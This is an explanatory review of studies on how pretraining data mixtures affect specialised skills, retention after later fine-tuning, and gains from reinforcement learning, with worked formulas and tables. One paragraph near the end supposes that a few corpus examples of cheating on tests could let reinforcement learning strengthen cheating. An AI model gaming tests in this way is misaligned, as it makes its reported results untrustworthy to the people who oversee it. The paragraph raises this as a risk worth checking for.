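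The method helps most when the general corpus has little relevant text. In a test on English-to-Japanese translation, the gain rose from about 2% to 5% as the share of Japanese in the general text fell from 10% to 0.1%. A long pretraining run repeats very small datasets too often. With 30 million tokens of music, adding the data only in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better than adding it from the start. With 3 million, the model overfit even when the data was added that late.

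To choose the share, the developers fitted a scaling law for the loss on held-out specialised text:

loss = A·T^a + C + G·T^g

The first two terms are the training loss, which falls as T grows because a is negative. The last term is the gap between held-out and training loss. It grows with repetition because g is positive. C, G and both exponents depend on δ.

Suppose the falling term is 2·T^−0.3 and the gap is 0.01·T^0.8, with T in billions of tokens. Without the constant C, the total is 1.07 at 10 billion tokens, 0.85 at 50 billion and 0.90 at 100 billion. Pretraining beyond about 50 billion tokens would then make the model worse at the specialised subject, so a longer run would need a smaller share of specialised data.

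The developers tested the law by fitting it to music runs with shares of up to 5% and forecasting the whole loss curve for a share of 10%. The forecast put the start of overfitting at around 70 billion tokens, and the measured losses followed it closely. However, the developers say elsewhere that the measured curve turns at about 50 billion, so the exact turning point is uncertain. After adding a second formula for the effect of fine-tuning, they also correctly predicted that a share of 2% would overtake 5% at around 280 billion tokens. A few short runs can therefore replace much of a compute-intensive search.

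### Keeping a skill through another round of fine-tuning

When a customer fine-tunes a released model for a new task, the model can lose what it learned in post-training. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a skill lasts longer if the post-training data is also included in pretraining.

One study pretrained models of 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens, post-trained them on music data and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. Pretraining included anywhere from none to all of the music data, with at most one pass over it. Post-training continued until the loss on held-out music text stopped improving.

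Early exposure made almost no difference to the models' performance on music immediately after post-training, but the models with more early exposure had forgotten less after the chemistry training.

In that comparison, models given music data early also trained on more of it in total. The team therefore ran a token-matched version in which each model trained on the music data exactly once, split between pretraining and post-training. Moving data into pretraining now made the immediate result worse, because it left less for the stage devoted to music, but it still improved retention after the chemistry training.

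Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split lies between the two extremes, which is true for a developer who cares about both results. They also found that retention improved consistently as more data moved into pretraining, so a developer who cares only about retention would have reason to move all of it.

The benefit mostly held at one billion parameters. Early exposure improved the trade-off between keeping the old skill and learning the new one when the post-training data was music or Tulu 3, a modern instruction mixture that includes some safety examples. With FLAN, an older instruction dataset, early exposure didn't noticeably change that trade-off, though the models kept more of their general ability.

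The team explains retention with a simplified model, a two-layer linear network that learns features of different strengths. If a feature that matters only for the post-training task has zero strength when pretraining ends, it stays at zero throughout post-training. The network then has to adjust features shared with other tasks instead, and the next round of fine-tuning overwrites them.

If post-training data makes up a fraction α of pretraining, a specialised feature of strength β has an effective strength of αβ. The network learns the feature once αβ passes a threshold. With β = 5 and a threshold of 0.1, a 1% share would be too small (0.05), but a 4% share would be enough (0.2). Later fine-tuning then does not change the feature, because the new data never activates it.

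That last step is an assumption, and much of the argument depends on it. A customer's data might well activate the same features, especially if the new task resembles the old one.

Feng and colleagues found some evidence in a larger model as well, the fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 7B. They trained it on chemistry and measured its loss on 50,000 of its original fine-tuning examples. When they compared examples that the fine-tuned model handled equally well, it forgot those familiar to the base model about a quarter as much as unfamiliar ones. This is a correlation, and familiar examples may be easier to retain for other reasons.

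A developer who can't change the corpus can instead use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Dropout also improved retention when the team used it in post-training. Combining it with early exposure worked better than either alone, although at one billion parameters it often made the models worse at predicting general web text.

### Reasoning data before reinforcement learning

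Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already produces, so it may depend even more on the corpus. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained four 8-billion-parameter models on one trillion tokens each. One used only general text. For the other three, questions with worked answers made up 20% of the training mix. These came from a small, high-quality set of 1.2 million examples with long reasoning for one model, a large and varied set of 336 billion tokens for another, and both sets for the third.

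The table gives average scores after each stage. All four models had the same supervised fine-tuning on the high-quality set, and the team then trained two of them with reinforcement learning. The tests changed between stages, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 | 37.9 |
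| Small, high-quality | 55.0 | 37.3 | — |
| Large, varied | 64.1 | 46.7 | — |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 | 56.7 |

After reinforcement learning, the model with both sets scored 45.2% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, compared with 12.3% for the model with neither.

Akter and colleagues say that the lead of the model pretrained with reasoning data grew at every stage. They base this on a score of 26.6 after SFT for the model without reasoning data, but that figure appears to be an average over several fine-tuning datasets. With the matching figure of 29.9, the lead was 11 points after pretraining, 21 after SFT and 19 after RL. The advantage clearly lasted, but it is less clear that it kept growing.

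The team also doubled the fine-tuning for the model pretrained without reasoning data. Its score rose to 34.0, still below that of every model pretrained with reasoning data. A much larger increase might close the gap, but the team did not try to match the roughly 200 billion tokens of reasoning data used to pretrain the other models.

Adding the high-quality set to the varied one made no difference to scores after pretraining, but raised them by 4.25 points after SFT. One possible reason is that the model had already seen its fine-tuning examples, as in specialised pretraining. Seeing them was not enough, however, since the model given the small, high-quality set alone did much worse. To fill 20% of pretraining, that model must have trained on its 1.2 million examples several times, so repetition may have contributed to its lower score, along with lack of variety.

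The best data for fine-tuning differed from the best data for pretraining. The three models with reasoning data averaged 45.0 after fine-tuning on the small, high-quality set and 31.5 after fine-tuning on the large, varied one. Doubling the varied data in fine-tuning left the overall average unchanged and lowered the mathematics score by about 5 points. Akter and colleagues therefore recommend variety in pretraining and quality in fine-tuning.

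### Why partial coverage leaves the most to gain

Web text makes it hard to know what a model has already learned. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled this by training models of 100 million parameters entirely on artificial arithmetic problems. The number of operations determined each problem's difficulty.

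In one experiment, pretraining covered problems with up to about 10 operations, and the share of the hardest ones varied from almost none to half. Reinforcement learning then used problems with 11 to 14 operations, and the test problems had 15 to 20. A model passed a test problem if at least one of 128 attempts got every step right.

Reinforcement learning added the most, over 22 percentage points, when 20% of the pretraining problems were hard. It added less when almost none were hard and when half were.

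The training method, GRPO, helps explain this. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and GRPO reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, there is no difference to learn from. With six attempts and a success rate of p, the chance of a mixed result is

1 − p⁶ − (1 − p)⁶

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that six independent attempts include both a success and a failure is 0.6% when p is 0.1%, 88% when p is 30%, and 6% when p is 99%. A model with too little coverage in pretraining almost never succeeds and gets hardly any signal from reinforcement learning, while one with too much already solves most of the problems and has little left to gain.

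The final score still rose with the share of hard problems in pretraining, even where the gain from reinforcement learning shrank, so a developer who wants the best finished model has no reason to hold them back. The partial mixture is most useful for showing what reinforcement learning can add.

A small amount of pretraining data from a setting can also be enough for reinforcement learning to extend a skill to it. In another experiment, the models learned to solve problems of every difficulty in one setting, such as animals in a zoo. A second setting, such as teachers in schools, appeared in pretraining only in the simplest problems, which had two operations. Reinforcement learning used both settings equally. The models failed to transfer their skill to the second setting when it made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, but at 1% they learned to solve problems in it with as many as 20 operations.

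Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2026) reach compatible advice in *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* by analysing a simple transformer on linear regression. They recommend balanced pretraining data, a few hard examples for SFT and, for reinforcement learning, many examples that are not too hard. However, they model reinforcement learning as regression on the final answer, without sampling, so their theory can't test the explanation about failed attempts.

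### Corpus composition and early reinforcement learning

Partial coverage can develop early in pretraining. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model, saved as it trained on 50 billion tokens, about 20% of them high-quality mathematics. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the GSM8K school mathematics problems from about 2% to 18%, though some runs from such early checkpoints did not improve at all. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as SFT followed by reinforcement learning, when SFT used one worked solution per problem.

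Reinforcement learning was less effective on MATH, a set of competition problems. The team tried two remedies. Increasing the model to 4 billion parameters raised scores before and after reinforcement learning, but the gain between them hardly changed. Keeping the smaller model and adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning to pretraining made the gain substantially larger. This second model also trained on 20% more text overall, though it seems unlikely that 10 billion tokens of unrelated text would have had the same effect.

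This result differs from the finding by Zhang and colleagues that more coverage can shrink the gain, probably because the models had different starting points. Competition problems were still very hard for Bansal and colleagues' model, so extra mathematics moved it from too little coverage towards partial coverage. A developer can check a base model's coverage by sampling several answers to each problem. In these experiments, the share of problems with at least one correct answer was a good guide to the score after reinforcement learning.

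### Predicting the level reached in chess

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to measure the relationship across many model sizes and training budgets. They pretrained models of 5 million to one billion parameters on records of human games. They then applied supervised fine-tuning on written-out lines of play, followed by reinforcement learning with rewards for solving chess puzzles. The joint experiments covered 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

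Over the range they tested, the puzzle score R followed

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

Here L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning and C₀ is a fixed reference amount of that compute. The first term is the score when C = C₀, and g is the number of points added by each tenfold increase in C.

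Models with lower pretraining loss reached higher scores. The rank correlation between loss and score had a strength of 0.93 at the smallest reference amount and 0.99 at the largest, where 1 is a perfect match. Models trained on more tokens also improved faster during reinforcement learning. As the total budget grew, the best share to devote to reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for a 20-million-parameter model.

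The same pattern appeared in a one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, though all 14 of its checkpoints came from a single pretraining run.

The chess models all trained on the same kind of text and differed in size and amount of training, so a lower loss means a better model of the same subject. The study doesn't show that loss can rank two corpora with different contents, which is what a corpus designer usually needs to do. Its results therefore don't necessarily contradict those of Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA, who found base-model scores too unreliable for choosing between training recipes.

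Pretraining loss also predicted single-attempt accuracy better than it did the range of solutions a model could find. In the larger chess models, reinforcement learning barely changed the share of puzzles solved in at least one of 16 attempts, and sometimes slightly lowered it. More pretraining was often a better way to raise that share.

### Training without separate stages

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang et al., 2026) questions whether training should be divided into stages at all. Pretraining, midtraining and SFT already minimise the same loss on different data. The paper shows that some forms of reinforcement learning also minimise this loss, if the data consists of the model's own successful answers.

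For a prompt x, the gradient of log p(success | x) equals the average gradient of log p(y | x) over the model's successful answers y. A gradient step to raise the chance of success is therefore equivalent to a step of SFT on those answers. In practice, the trainer weights each correct answer by one over the success rate. If two of eight attempts are correct, those two each get a weight of 4 and the other six get zero.

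All the stages then fit into one loss:

loss at time t = −Σ_s λ_s(t) · (average of log p(y | x) over source s)

Here λ_s(t) is the share of data drawn from source s at time t. In conventional training, nearly all the weight shifts abruptly from one source to the next. Song and colleagues instead let the sources overlap.

One team compared unified training with staged training, using a 124-million-parameter model, 20 billion tokens of general text, 510 million tokens of worked puzzle solutions, and reinforcement learning on new puzzles. Unified training mixed the worked solutions into the last part of pretraining and kept using them during reinforcement learning. For the same total compute, its best configurations solved more puzzles than the best staged ones, whether allowed one attempt or 16 per puzzle. The team also reports that unified training can preserve more of a model's broader abilities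 and gives it a better starting point for learning new tasks.

If this holds for large models, corpus design becomes a matter of scheduling when the model sees each kind of data, and exposure before post-training would be a normal choice instead of a special method. The approach is easiest to apply where a program can check the answers. It doesn't cover methods such as DPO that directly lower the probability of rejected answers, because its loss gives wrong answers a weight of zero or more.

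### What may carry over to values

Better retention seems the most likely result to carry over. The explanation by Feng and colleagues doesn't depend on the subject of the data, and SafeLM's greater resistance to harmless fine-tuning could be the same effect. Feng and colleagues' experiment with Tulu 3 comes closest to a direct test, but it measured the loss over the whole mixture, so the model might have retained the safety examples less well than the rest.

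The reinforcement learning results are harder to apply to values such as honesty and restraint, because these experiments rewarded the same skill that the corpus had taught. Developers often have no automatic check for such values, and rewarding correct answers may not reinforce them. This may be why OpenAI found that documents about AI behaviour made little consistent difference after reasoning training. A closer parallel to these experiments would be to pretrain on examples of an assistant admitting its mistakes, then reward such admissions in reinforcement learning.

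The result about small amounts of data could also apply to bad behaviour. If 1% of simple examples is enough for reinforcement learning to build on, a modest number of examples of cheating on tests might also be enough where cheating earns the same reward as success. None of these experiments tested that, but the possibility is a reason to check what the corpus contains about any behaviour that the reward might encourage by accident.

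### Testing the corpus after the next round

In the music experiment, the benefit of early exposure appeared only after the chemistry training, so a developer relying on a standard evaluation could have rejected a useful corpus.

A developer choosing between corpora should therefore pretrain a model on each, give the models the same post-training, and then fine-tune them again on an unrelated task. Feng and colleagues repeated this last step at several learning rates, which matters because a model can seem to forget less by learning less of the new task. A fair comparison uses models that have learned the new task equally well.

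This extra test can be short. In one of the team's experiments with one-billion-parameter models, the ranking of the training methods was visible after 6% of the final round and did not change after that.
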